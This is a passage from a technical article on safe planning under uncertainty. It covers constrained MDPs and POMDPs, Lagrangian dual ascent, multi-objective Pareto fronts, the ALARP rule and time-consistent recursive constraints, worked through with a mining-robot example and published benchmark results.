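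Linear programming also shows how much randomisation a problem can need. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, not counting the requirement that the unknowns be at least 0. The program has one such constraint per state and one per budget. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive unknown, so with $k$ budgets the policy needs at most $k$ extra actions across all states. With a single budget, the agent has to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions.

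The solution can also be carried out by dividing the frequencies, as in the general recipe, which gives a policy that gambles with probability 4/9 whenever the type is unknown. This policy also earns 41.25 and has the same discounted cost as the coin toss, but it wrecks the robot in 5.7% of runs, because some of its wrecks happen later and are discounted more. If the designer leaves the cost undiscounted and limits the actual probability of a wreck to 5%, tossing a fresh coin before every action earns at most about 40.7, while a single toss at the start still earns 41.25. A policy that depends only on the current state is then no longer good enough. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) studies problems of this type, in which the objective and the constraints have different discount factors.

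### Drawing lots over risk

The robot's risk is 5% before the coin toss. Afterwards, it is zero if the coin lands tails and 10%, twice the permitted risk, if it lands heads.

For the mining company this hardly matters, since it could get the same result by sending every second robot in its fleet to gamble. It matters more if a wreck could injure the crew working nearby, because the company would be choosing at random which crew to endanger. One could reasonably object that each crew is entitled to the 5% limit when its robot starts work. This objection also applies to B, because its 10% risk after a miss depends on luck, as the coin does. Someone who wants the limit to hold whatever has happened so far has to choose C and accept 37.5.

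The remaining objection is to randomness that the designer introduced deliberately. Szepesvári's point about accountability applies, since an engineer may have to explain to an injured worker that the machine took the risk because of a coin toss. Avoiding the coin toss reduces the mining company's return by 2.25 per deposit, or about 5%, which seems a modest loss for a policy that is easier to defend. A formal ban on randomised policies would not rule out such gambles, though. If the robot measures the air temperature to many decimal places, it can gamble whenever the last digit is even, which makes the policy deterministic but leaves the risk the same.

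### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

Many solvers avoid the linear program, because it needs a complete list of states. They use the Lagrangian, which subtracts from the reward a price $\lambda$ for every unit of cost above the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_R^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_C^{\pi} - \hat{c}\big)$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}$ and $V_C^{\pi}$ are the policy's expected return and expected cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary planning problem with a penalised reward. The solver alternates between solving that problem and correcting the price:

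$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(V_C^{\pi} - \hat{c})\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy's expected cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. This procedure is called dual ascent, and $\alpha$ is its step size. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier.

For the mining robot, suppose the price starts at 0 and the step size is 2,400. The best policy is A, whose discounted cost of 0.05 exceeds the budget by 0.025, so the price rises to 60, then 120, then 180. That is above the critical price of 150, so the robot switches to C. C costs nothing, so the price falls back to 120, and the solver then alternates between A and C. Over many rounds it uses each policy half the time, and this mixture is the coin toss that solves the problem. If the solver returned only its latest policy, it would return either A, which exceeds the budget,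 or C, which leaves the budget unused.

The Lagrangian can also show how close a policy is to optimal. For any nonnegative multiplier, its maximum over all policies is at least the best return achievable within the budget. With a multiplier of 120, the maximum is 45 − 6 + 3 = 42, so no permitted policy can beat one with a return of 41.25 by more than 0.75. With the right multiplier, the maximum equals the best return achievable within the budget. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves that this also holds for total costs, under suitable conditions.

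### Hidden states

A constrained POMDP uses the same budgets but replaces states with beliefs, and $C(b,a)$ is the average cost of action $a$ under belief $b$. The linear program would need an unknown for every pair of belief and action, and most problems have infinitely many beliefs. Jamgochian reviews methods for getting around this problem.

Point-based value iteration computes values only at a sample of beliefs. For an ordinary POMDP, it stores the reward each plan would earn from each state. For a constrained POMDP, it must also store each plan's costs. Because the best action depends on how much of the cost budget is left, one variant adds the remaining budget to the state.

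Approximate linear programming restricts the program above to a finite set of reachable beliefs. It solves the program, adds beliefs that a good policy would need, and solves it again. Methods like these compute a policy for every situation in advance and have handled problems with thousands of states.

CC-POMCP instead plans only from the current belief, which allows much larger state spaces. The name might suggest a chance constraint, but the method limits expected cost. It combines the tree search of POMCP with dual ascent. In each simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

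$$Q_R(b,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(b,a) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log N(b)}{N(b,a)}}$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the average return and cost recorded so far and $N$ counts visits. The last term, weighted by $\kappa$, sends the search towards actions it has rarely tried. After each simulation, CC-POMCP looks at the action that currently seems best at the root of the tree and adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing that action's estimated cost with the budget. When time runs out, it can randomise between actions whose penalised values are nearly equal. The planner then updates the budget for the next step, by subtracting the expected cost of the current action and dividing by $\gamma$. Replanning can still go wrong, since, as *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports, the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate Bellman's principle of optimality.

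### Continuous spaces

CC-POMCP requires small, discrete sets of actions and observations. If either is continuous, every simulation produces a new branch and the tree never gets deep. Jamgochian's extension uses progressive widening, which adds a branch to a node only while the node has at most $kN^{\alpha}$ branches after $N$ visits. The parameters $k$ and $\alpha$ control the shape of the tree. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, a node visited 100 times has about ten branches.

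The method has three versions. CPOMCP-DPW only adds progressive widening, so after the first step each observation branch contains a single simulated state, and the search behaves as if the agent would soon know the exact state. CPOMCPOW gradually builds a belief at each branch from weighted samples. CPFT-DPW searches over beliefs directly, representing each as a set of samples.

He tested them on three problems. The first adds a cliff to LightDark. The agent starts near position 2 and has to stop near 0, the light is around 10, and each step beyond 12 has a cost of 1. In Van der Pol Tag, the agent chases a partly hidden target and has a budget for accurate observations. Spillpoint again involves storing carbon dioxide underground, with a budget of zero for leaks. The table gives the mean discounted reward and cost over 100 runs of LightDark, 50 of Van der Pol Tag and 10 of Spillpoint.

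| Problem and measure | CPOMCPOW | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCP-DPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, reward | 17.1 ± 6.8 | 51.9 ± 4.0 | −6.5 ± 3.5 |
| LightDark, cost (budget 0.1) | 0.090 ± 0.026 | 0.044 ± 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Tag, reward | 24.5 ± 2.9 | −0.6 ± 2.1 | 12.5 ± 3.2 |
| Tag, cost (budget 2.5) | 1.57 ± 0.10 | 1.05 ± 0.08 | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| Spillpoint, reward | 3.93 ± 0.53 | 4.19 ± 0.47 | 3.17 ± 0.58 |
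| Spillpoint, cost (budget 0) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The planners mostly stayed within their budgets, except on Spillpoint, where a cost of 0.001 slightly exceeded the budget of zero. CPOMCPOW's cost on LightDark was so close to the limit that its true average may be above it. The ranking of the three planners means little, because each used different rough policies to estimate what happens beyond the search tree.

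All three left much of the budget in Tag unused, and a further experiment suggests a reason. The search applies a single cost weight $\lambda$ throughout the tree, even where there is no danger. It also averages costs over everything it tried, including mistakes the agent would never make. From the start of LightDark, a move of 5 towards the light is harmless because the agent can still turn back, but the search estimated its cost at 0.32, three times the budget. When Jamgochian passed only the lowest cost among the available continuations back up the tree, the estimate dropped to 0.00 and the search correctly favoured that move.

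The limit holds only if the search runs long enough, and Jamgochian warns that widening may miss branches with high costs. His later planner, COBeTS, reduces this problem by choosing between ready-made controllers that each run for several steps. If every controller is guaranteed to stay within its assigned budget, the whole plan satisfies the constraint however early the search stops, but designing such controllers is then the difficult part.

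### When the average hides a disaster

Chatterjee and colleagues stress that their minimum return, unlike the limit in a constrained POMDP, must hold "always, not just on average". A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still allow a rare disaster, because many safe runs keep the average low.

Suppose a delivery company measures damage in euros and limits expected damage to 1 euro per trip. One policy scrapes a wall on every trip, causing 1 euro of damage each time. Another causes no damage on 9,999 trips out of 10,000 and 10,000 euros of damage on the remaining one. Both average 1 euro per trip, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. A tail measure such as CVaR would. The average damage over the worst 1% of trips is 1 euro for the first policy and 100 euros for the second.

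For a company that pays for its own repairs, the two policies are about equally good, and an average is the correct measure. It is the wrong measure when the harm cannot be spread over many runs. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with a torque limit, where exceeding the limit even once may permanently damage the hardware, however far below it the arm stays the rest of the time.

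Limiting the average still gives some protection against disasters. By Markov's inequality, the chance of doing at least 10,000 euros of damage on a trip is at most 1 in 10,000 under this budget, and the bound is proportionately lower for greater damage. The designer can also define a cost that grows faster than the damage in euros. If the cost of an accident is the square of the damage, the first policy still has an expected cost of 1 per trip, but the second has an expected cost of 10,000. This works if the damage happens in a single step, but if it builds up over several steps, the state would have to include the running total.

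### Turning an average into a probability

Supporters of expected cost can also reply that the designer chooses the cost function. With an undiscounted charge of 1 for the first failure, the expected cost already equals the probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues use a version that doesn't need to record whether the agent has already failed. For a run of $n$ steps and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, they charge

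$$1 - \frac{\delta}{n} \ \text{ for each unsafe step} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\delta}{n} \ \text{ for each safe one}$$

and require the average total to be at most 0. Without discounting, this means that the average number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The probability of having any unsafe step cannot be higher than that average, so it is also at most $\delta$. The reverse does not hold, and the constraint rejects some policies that are safe enough, namely those that rarely fail but stay in the unsafe region for a long time when they do.

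Discounting weakens the guarantee, sometimes severely. The humanoid robot that Mestres and colleagues trained makes 50 decisions per second in ten-second runs, or 500 steps per run. If a designer used a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 1%, a robot that fell only on the last step could fall in 30% of its runs and still meet the constraint. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the error and a tighter constant that removes it but makes the robot's behavior more cautious.

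Their experiments are perhaps the best practical argument for limiting expected cost. Learning tended to stall when they limited the failure probability directly, possibly because the algorithm can learn little from a signal that only records whether a run failed. They instead trained the robots with a smoothed expected-cost constraint, which also rewards staying away from the edge of the safe region. On a squatting task, their method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty weight during training, and earned a similar reward. A fixed penalty weight did equally well once they had found the right value, but that value varied a lot between tasks.

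### Use in current research

A limit on expected cost remains the default constraint in safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn its policy from experience. Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP the "prevalent formalism" of recent years, and Mestres and colleagues call limits on expected cumulative cost a common approach. Both are judgements by researchers who work with the model, not counts of papers. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the preference to the many classical results that CMDPs share with ordinary MDPs.

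Many CMDP algorithms meet the budget only once learning has finished. One method addresses this by keeping a set of possible models of the environment that fit the data so far, and accepting a policy only if its expected cost stays within a tightened budget in every model. As data accumulates, the models differ less, and the agent can try a wider range of policies. The theory guarantees, with high probability, that every policy tried during learning meets the budget, provided that the designer can supply enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy at the start. The guarantee covers each policy's average cost over possible runs, so a single training run can still far exceed the budget.

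## Keeping the whole trade-off in view

A designer who sets a budget before planning gets back a single policy, and does not learn how much reward the robot would have gained under a slightly looser budget or lost under a tighter one. The alternative is to treat safety and performance as separate objectives throughout planning, compute every policy that could be somebody's best choice, and let a person pick one.

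Whiteson and Roijers describe two situations that justify the extra work. In one, nobody knows the priorities until after planning. For example, a company that produces several resources may not have time to plan again whenever market prices change. In the other, people cannot put numbers on their priorities but can choose between concrete options, such as medical treatments with different chances of a cure, side effects and death. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues write in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* that decision makers often find their preferences hard to specify and would prefer to see a range of alternatives. Their example is road maintenance, where planners must balance cost against traffic delays.

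Whiteson and Roijers go further and place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to combine the objectives in advance. Their position seems too strong for harms that have a market price, but more convincing when the harm is an injury.

### The mining robot's options

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. The table compares the robot's six policies on mean return and the undiscounted probability of a wreck.

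| Policy | Probability of a wreck | Mean return | Undominated among the six? | Needed if the robot may draw lots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mine for type 1 at once | 10% | 45 | yes | yes |
| B: safe mining once, then mine for type 1 | 4% | 39 | yes | no |
| C: safe mining until it succeeds | 0% | 37.5 | yes | yes |
| D: safe mining twice, then sense | 0% | 37 | no | no |
| E: safe mining once, then sense | 0% | 35 | no | no |
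| F: sense first | 0% | 25 | no | no |

On a graph with risk on the horizontal axis and mean return on the vertical axis, D, E and F lie directly below C. B lies below the straight line from C to A, because a lottery between A and C has a mean return of 40.5 at B's risk of 4%.

The full Pareto front of deterministic policies is infinite, even for this small problem. A robot that makes $k$ safe attempts before mining for type 1 has a mean return of $37.5 + 7.5 \times 0.2^k$ and a wreck probability of $0.1 \times 0.4^k$. Each extra attempt lowers both the return and the wreck probability, so none of these policies dominates another. If the robot may choose between policies at random, however, A and C are enough, because each policy with $k \geq 1$ is dominated by some lottery between them.

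A and C form a convex coverage set, which contains, for every weighting of the objectives, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. Lotteries between the two give the points that weighted sums miss. According to Whiteson and Roijers, a planner needs the full Pareto front only when lotteries are unacceptable and the person's preferences are not a weighted sum of the objectives. They give the example of choosing between radiation and chemotherapy.

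Varying the budget traces out the same front. If the designer permits a wreck probability of up to $\delta$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 10%, the best lottery earns $37.5 + 75\delta$, so each additional percentage point of risk adds 0.75 to the return. Without lotteries, the best return rises in steps, from 37.8 at a limit of 1.6% to 39 at 4% and 45 at 10%. A designer who sets a limit of 9% therefore gets B, with a return of 39, and might reconsider the limit on seeing that raising it to 10% would add 6.

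The options also depend on whether policies may use memory. Whiteson and Roijers restate White's example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between 3 units of gold, 3 units of silver, or 1 of each. With a discount factor of 1/2, always taking the mixture yields 2 of each metal. Alternating between gold and silver, starting with gold, yields 4 gold and 2 silver, so it dominates the mixture. A planner that considers only memoryless deterministic policies would still include the mixture as a compromise between gold and silver.

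### Optimistic linear support

A planner could find a coverage set by trying weights at random, but it would repeat a lot of work and never know when to stop. Optimistic linear support chooses the weights more carefully. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, illustrate it with two objectives:

1. The planner puts all the weight on one objective and then on the other, and solves both problems. In the example, the resulting policies have values (1, 8) and (7, 2).
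2. It finds the corner weights, where two of the policies found so far tie for the best score. Here this happens at equal weights, where both score 4.5.
3. It calculates how much a new policy could improve the score at each corner. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so halfway between the two solved problems it cannot exceed the average of their scores, 8 and 7. The possible improvement is therefore at most 3.
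4. It solves the problem at the corner with the largest possible improvement. This yields a policy worth (5, 6), which scores 5.5 and creates new corners at weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the first objective.
5. It repeats the process until no corner offers an improvement.

For the mining robot, putting all the weight on return gives A, and putting it all on safety gives C, if the planner breaks ties by return. A and C tie when the penalty for a wreck is 75. Solving the problem with that penalty finds nothing better, so the set is complete and the planner stops after three runs.

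The POMDP version, OLSAR, saves time by storing each plan's value on every objective from every state and using these values as the starting point for the next set of weights. The starting points get better as the search goes on because the corner weights move closer together. If each single-objective solution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, the final set contains a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the best score for every possible weighting.

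Roijers and colleagues tested OLSAR on Tiger, where an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The agent can listen before opening a door, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. In the standard version, the rewards are 10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening. Roijers and colleagues made the tiger a separate objective because it is hard to say how much treasure would justify the risk of meeting it. They also tested OLSAR on a problem where a robot looks for the way out of a maze with 20 states.

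| Problem | Objectives | OLSAR | Same method without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.53 s | 0.87 s |
| Tiger | 3 | about 2 s | about ten times longer |
| Maze | 2 | 291 minutes | unfinished after 11 hours |

After two seconds on the two-objective Tiger problem, random weights with reuse still had about a thousand times OLSAR's error. Nearly five hours for a 20-state maze is slow, but it gives the designer answers for every budget at once. Roijers and colleagues suggest using this set of answers to explore which budgets a constrained POMDP could meet.

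### Safety first, with some slack

Someone still has to choose a policy from the set. One rule is lexicographic order, which compares policies on safety first and uses performance only to break ties. For the mining robot, this rule selects C, a sensible choice. In other problems, it can select a policy with a much lower reward for a tiny gain in safety.

Lesser and Abate, in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority*, therefore add slack. If $p_{\text{safe}}(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ stays in the safe states and $p^{*}_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest probability any policy can achieve, the planner minimises expected cost over the policies with

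$$p_{\text{safe}}(\pi) \ge p^{*}_{\text{safe}} - \eta$$

A chance constraint sets an absolute limit, whereas the slack $\eta$ is relative to the best achievable safety, $p^{*}_{\text{safe}}$. The problem therefore always has a solution, but the solution may be dangerous. If the safest policy is 70% safe, a slack of 10% permits a policy that is only 60% safe, so the designer should check $p^{*}_{\text{safe}}$ before accepting the result.

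Lesser and Abate divide the slack $\eta$ equally over the $N$ steps. At each belief, the planner finds the safest action, keeps every action whose safety is within $\eta/N$ of that action's safety, and picks the one with the lowest cost. They prove that the total loss of safety is then at most $\eta$. Each stored plan has a safety value and a cost value, and the planner must assume the same future actions for both. Otherwise the two values could belong to different policies, a mistake Lesser and Abate found in an earlier lexicographic method for POMDPs.

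The first case study is a boiler that gradually clogs. Noisy sensors measure its degradation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the boiler counts as broken at 80. Fuel costs rise with degradation, and each cleaning costs 100 euros. With no slack, the planner cleaned the boiler at least every other day and spent more than 1,000 euros over 30 days, whatever the starting condition. With a slack of 0.1, it cleaned the boiler once if degradation started above 26 and otherwise not at all, and the probability of a breakdown rose by at most 0.1. Planning took 128 seconds instead of 1,646.

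The paper gives the slack per step as 1/30, although 0.1 divided by 30 steps is 1/300. This may be a misprint. If the paper did use 1/30, its theorem would allow a total loss of safety of up to 1, and only the computed results would support the limit of 0.1.

In the second study, a heater must keep a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five steps while running as little as possible. The planner divides the temperature range into small cells, and the possible error from this uses up 0.27 of the 0.3 total slack. In practice, safety never fell by more than about 0.1, and for some starting temperatures the heater ran almost half as often.

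Dividing the slack by step can also make the planner too cautious. Suppose the mining robot makes ten decisions with a total slack of 5%, or 0.5% per step. B fits within the total and earns more than C. But gambling lowers safety by 10 percentage points at the step where it happens, so the planner forbids it at every step and returns C. It would allow the gamble only with a total slack of 100%. The method guarantees the required safety but may not find the best policy that meets it.

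### As low as reasonably practicable

In the United Kingdom, safety decisions often follow the ALARP principle, which requires a company to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences* (Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly, 2016) turns this principle into a rule for choosing among the plans that a multi-objective tree search finds.

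The search simulates many possible futures and keeps the undominated plans. Simulation is unreliable for rare disasters, so Eastwood and colleagues calculate risk with separate models of the hazards. The planner uses these models during the search to rule out actions that are too dangerous and to get a risk value that it tries to minimise.

They tested the search on a robot that has to cross a four-by-four grid without slipping off a cliff. With a 50% chance of slipping, 100,000 simulations were enough to find a safe plan. They then reduced the chance of slipping to one in a million and the acceptable risk of a fall to one in a hundred million. The simulations now had at best a 10% chance of including even one fall, and the planner sent the robot along the edge in five moves. With a risk model, it chose a seven-move route that stayed one square further from the edge.

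The ALARP rule sorts the candidate plans from safest to riskiest and compares each with the next. It moves to the riskier plan only if the cost of staying with the safer one is grossly disproportionate to the risk avoided. Eastwood and colleagues mention £5 million per life saved as a possible threshold. Their pseudocode appears to reverse the test, since it keeps the safer plan when the cost is grossly disproportionate. They do not report any trials of the rule.

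The rule's result can also depend on options it doesn't select. Suppose the mining company considers it grossly disproportionate to give up more than 60 units of return per wreck avoided. Choosing C over B gives up 1.5 units and avoids an expected 0.04 wrecks, or 37.5 units per wreck, so the rule stops at C. If B is not on the list, C is compared directly with A and gives up 75 units per wreck avoided, so the rule moves to A. Adding B therefore lowers the risk from 10% to zero, even though B is not selected.

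This cannot happen if the list is a convex coverage set, because the extra return per unit of risk falls from one plan to the next. However, a fixed threshold then selects the same policy as a penalty of the same size, here 60. The remaining advantage over a penalty is that people can see the alternatives and question the threshold before the robot acts.

### More objectives and larger problems

The number of options can grow quickly with the number of objectives. If the designer adds the worst-case return as a third objective for the mining robot, all six policies become undominated, because D, E and F each beat C on it. A person can compare six policies, but a list of several hundred would be little help. A coverage set keeps the list shorter, and the designer can shorten it further by accepting a small error.

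The planning problem may also be too large. A robot that has to visit several places must remember which ones it has already dealt with. There are 32,768 possible combinations for 15 places and about a trillion for 40. A 2025 method by Hentges, Budd and colleagues, in *CHiPS*, divides the places into clusters and finds the Pareto-optimal policies for each cluster. It then treats each policy as a single action in a smaller problem that covers the whole mission.

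The evaluation compared CHiPS with a method that solves the whole problem directly. A robot had to trade the time it spent against the value of the work it completed. The measure of quality was the area under the resulting front.

| Mission | Places | Direct method | CHiPS | Share of the best front's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting underwater data | 10 | 26 s | 24–39 s | 99% |
| Collecting underwater data | 15 | 2,309 s | 51–77 s | 98–99% |
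| Inspecting wind turbines | 15 | 1,939 s | 39–50 s | 92–98% |
| Collecting underwater data | 40 | not solved | 651–2,067 s | unknown |
| Resupplying wildfire stations | 40 | not solved | 333–407 s | unknown |

CHiPS was up to 50 times faster than the direct method, but little or no faster with 10 places. Two of the direct method's times exceed the 30-minute limit that Hentges and colleagues state, so the limit may not have covered the whole run. CHiPS loses some quality because the robot cannot return to a cluster to do work it skipped the first time. It still calculates each policy's expected time and reward exactly, so a person choosing from the list sees correct numbers even if some better options are missing.

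None of these missions has safety as an objective. CHiPS also assumes the robot can get from any place to any other with probability 1, which excludes permanent failures such as the mining robot's wreck. CHiPS could handle harms the robot survives, for instance by counting minor collisions as a cost.

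## Whether the promise still holds during execution

A limit on expected cost or on the probability of failure applies to the plan as evaluated at the start. As the robot carries out the plan and learns more, the remaining risk can rise well above the limit even though the plan as a whole still meets it. Some researchers want the requirement to hold at every later moment too. One can also argue that meeting it at the start is enough, however the run turns out.

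### Haviv's counterexample

This question does not arise in ordinary planning because, by Bellman's principle of optimality, a plan that is optimal from the starting state is also optimal from every state it can reach. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting property, time consistency, as meaning that the original plan is still optimal if the planner solves the problem again at a later step.

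Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that this property can fail when a constraint limits an average. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. With probability 1/2, the agent enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where it makes its only decision. Action $a$ earns 10 dollars per step. Action $b$ earns 20 dollars per step but leads to a region where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

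If the agent plans to choose $b$, the expected share is (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so it has to plan on $a$. But an agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. The only permitted plan therefore stops being optimal once the agent reaches $y$, although nothing bad has happened on the way.

### The rover in the cave

The same effect that makes Haviv's agent too cautious can make an agent reckless. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to pass through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, which has a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The designer limits the expected cost to 5. The rover receives a reading of the terrain in A that is correct 80%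 of the time.

The two readings are equally likely. After the reading "rocky", tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8 and its expected cost is 8. After "clear", its expected cost is 2. The average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which equals the budget, so the optimal policy takes tunnel A whatever the reading. Half the time, the rover enters a tunnel with an expected cost well above the budget, although a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning randomised policies would not prevent it, because always taking tunnel A is a deterministic policy.

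Replanning during execution can enforce the budget but reduce the reward. After the reading "rocky", a planner that applies the budget of 5 again will reject tunnel A. Ho and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the cave in which tunnel B also causes some damage. Heading for A and entering it regardless of the readings earns 12, and choosing B at the start earns 10. Both have an expected cost of 5. The rover that replanned headed for A, then abandoned that plan after bad readings. It earned 6.12 on average, less than if it had chosen B at the start.

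### Limits that depend on luck

Chong and colleagues reply to Haviv that the original plan does remain optimal, but for a problem with a different limit. Suppose that the plan reaches a certain history with probability $p$, that no cost has arisen so far, and that the expected cost over all the other histories is $\bar{c}$. The limit that applies after this history is then

$$\frac{\hat{c} - (1-p)\,\bar{c}}{p}$$

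In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 5%, which rules out $b$. In the cave, it is (5 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 8 after a bad reading, which permits tunnel A. A planner that uses the adjusted limit keeps to its original plan. RAO* makes the same adjustment when it divides execution risk among beliefs, so the mining robot's limit rises from 5% to 12.5% after a miss.

Carpentier and colleagues prove that both chance constraints and expected-cost constraints lose time consistency if the planner keeps the original limit and looks only at the current state. They restore time consistency by letting decisions also depend on the probability distribution of the state, including states the system could have reached but did not. They concede that the resulting equation is impossible to solve in practice. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints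 in Expectation* (2022) replaces the distribution with a finite number of extra variables, including the current level of the constraint.

Adjusted limits make the planner consistent but not necessarily sensible. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person with a 1% chance of winning a lottery wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. Living frugally would leave them broke 20% of the time. If they live frugally after losing, the adjusted limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. The limit therefore allows the winner to squander everything, because a win is so rare that its consequences barely affect the average.

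Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decision can influence. At $y$, the agent can no longer enter the bad region, so that region should not count against it. This makes $b$ the right choice, but the expected share of time in bad states, measured from the start, is then 15%, which breaks the original promise of 12.5%.

Haviv preferred to limit the share of time in bad states on every run, with probability 1. This prevents the lottery winner from squandering the money. In his example, however, no policy meets the limit, because half of all runs end in the region where 20% of the time is spent in bad states. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, found that limits on every run and limits on the average are equivalent for some classes of problem but lead to different policies in many others.

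### Recursive constraints

Ho and colleagues keep the expected-cost limit but apply it after every history that the policy can produce. Let $W(h_t)$ be the discounted expected cost of the actions taken so far, calculated from the agent's belief at the time of each action. In a recursively constrained POMDP, a policy has to satisfy

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^{t}\, V_C^{\pi}(b_t) \le \hat{c} \qquad \text{for every reachable history } h_t$$

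where $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost from now on. An equivalent way to apply the rule is to track an allowance $d$ for future cost:

$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The expected future cost must never exceed the allowance. CC-POMCP updates its budget the same way while it acts, but here the planner must satisfy all future allowances when it makes the plan. The update does not involve the probability of the latest observation, so a bad reading cannot raise the allowance. In the cave, the allowance is still 5 after the reading "rocky", and the rover may not enter tunnel A.

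Suppose the mining robot's designer sets a budget of 5% and assigns a wreck an undiscounted cost of 1. Policy A (mine for type 1 at once) has an expected cost of 10%, so it exceeds the budget from the start. Policy B (make one safe attempt, then mine for type 1) has an expected cost of 4% at the start, which is within the budget. If the safe attempt is unsuccessful, the robot still has its full 5% budget, but mining for type 1 carries a 10% risk of a wreck, so B then exceeds the budget too.

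The fair coin toss between A and C also passes at the start, with an expected cost of 5%. But if the robot draws A and mines for type 1, that action's expected cost of 10% enters the history and lowers the allowance to −5%. The rule therefore forbids the gamble at any time, whatever lottery selects it. The best remaining policy is C (safe mining until it succeeds), so the mean return falls from 41.25 to 37.5. The rule would also forbid a policy of gambling whenever the last digit of the temperature is even.

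The result depends on leaving the cost undiscounted. With a discount factor of 1/2, the allowance would double from 5% to 10% after a miss, and B would pass.

The coin toss also shows why deterministic policies suffice. Suppose an optimal policy randomises between two actions after some history. The next history includes the action the agent took, so each action and its continuation must meet the rule separately. The planner can then drop the action with the lower reward without breaking any constraint. Repeating this at every history gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

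Ho and colleagues also prove that the agent needs only the belief and the allowance to act optimally. A plan that is optimal for the starting belief and budget is still optimal for any later belief and allowance, which restores Bellman's principle.

The recursive rule limits expected cost, not actual damage. If the rover enters a tunnel with an expected cost of 2 and hits a rock, $W$ increases by 2, not 10. Ho and colleagues consider this a suitable compromise when states are hidden, because a rule against any damage would often leave the agent with no permitted action.

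### What the recursive rule cost in tests

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, builds a tree of histories and stores the allowance at each one. It removes branches whose lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance and uses a precomputed lowest-cost policy beyond the edge of the tree. If ARCS stops by itself, its policy meets every constraint and is within a chosen error of the best, but it may fail to stop on some problems.

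They compared it with CGCP, a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs, both with a fixed plan and with replanning at every step. The table gives the share of runs in which the allowance became negative, followed by the mean reward. The numbers after RockSample are the grid size and the number of rocks.

| Problem | Budget | CGCP, fixed plan | CGCP, replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave, simplified | 5 | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
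| Tiger | 3 | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| RockSample (4, 4) | 1 | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample (5, 7) | 1 | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample (7, 8) | 1 | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

ARCS never broke the recursive rule, but its loss of reward ranged from 2% on the middle RockSample problem to 39% on the largest. The rule does not account for all of this loss. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget on the middle problem so high that it excluded nothing, ARCS guaranteed a reward of 14.9 after five minutes, while the standard planner SARSOP guaranteed 23.9.

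CGCP only has to keep the average cost, measured from the start, within the budget, and it did so apart from small excesses. The violation rates therefore show how often the two requirements differ, not that CGCP failed at its own task. The replanning results are harder to excuse, because that agent updated its allowance at every step and still exceeded it on five of the six problems. Ho and colleagues write that replanning lowered the violation rate, but in their table it rose from 51% to 78% on the smallest RockSample problem.

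### Budgets that no run may exceed

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the average altogether. With an anytime constraint, the actual cost so far must stay within the budget at every step, with probability 1:

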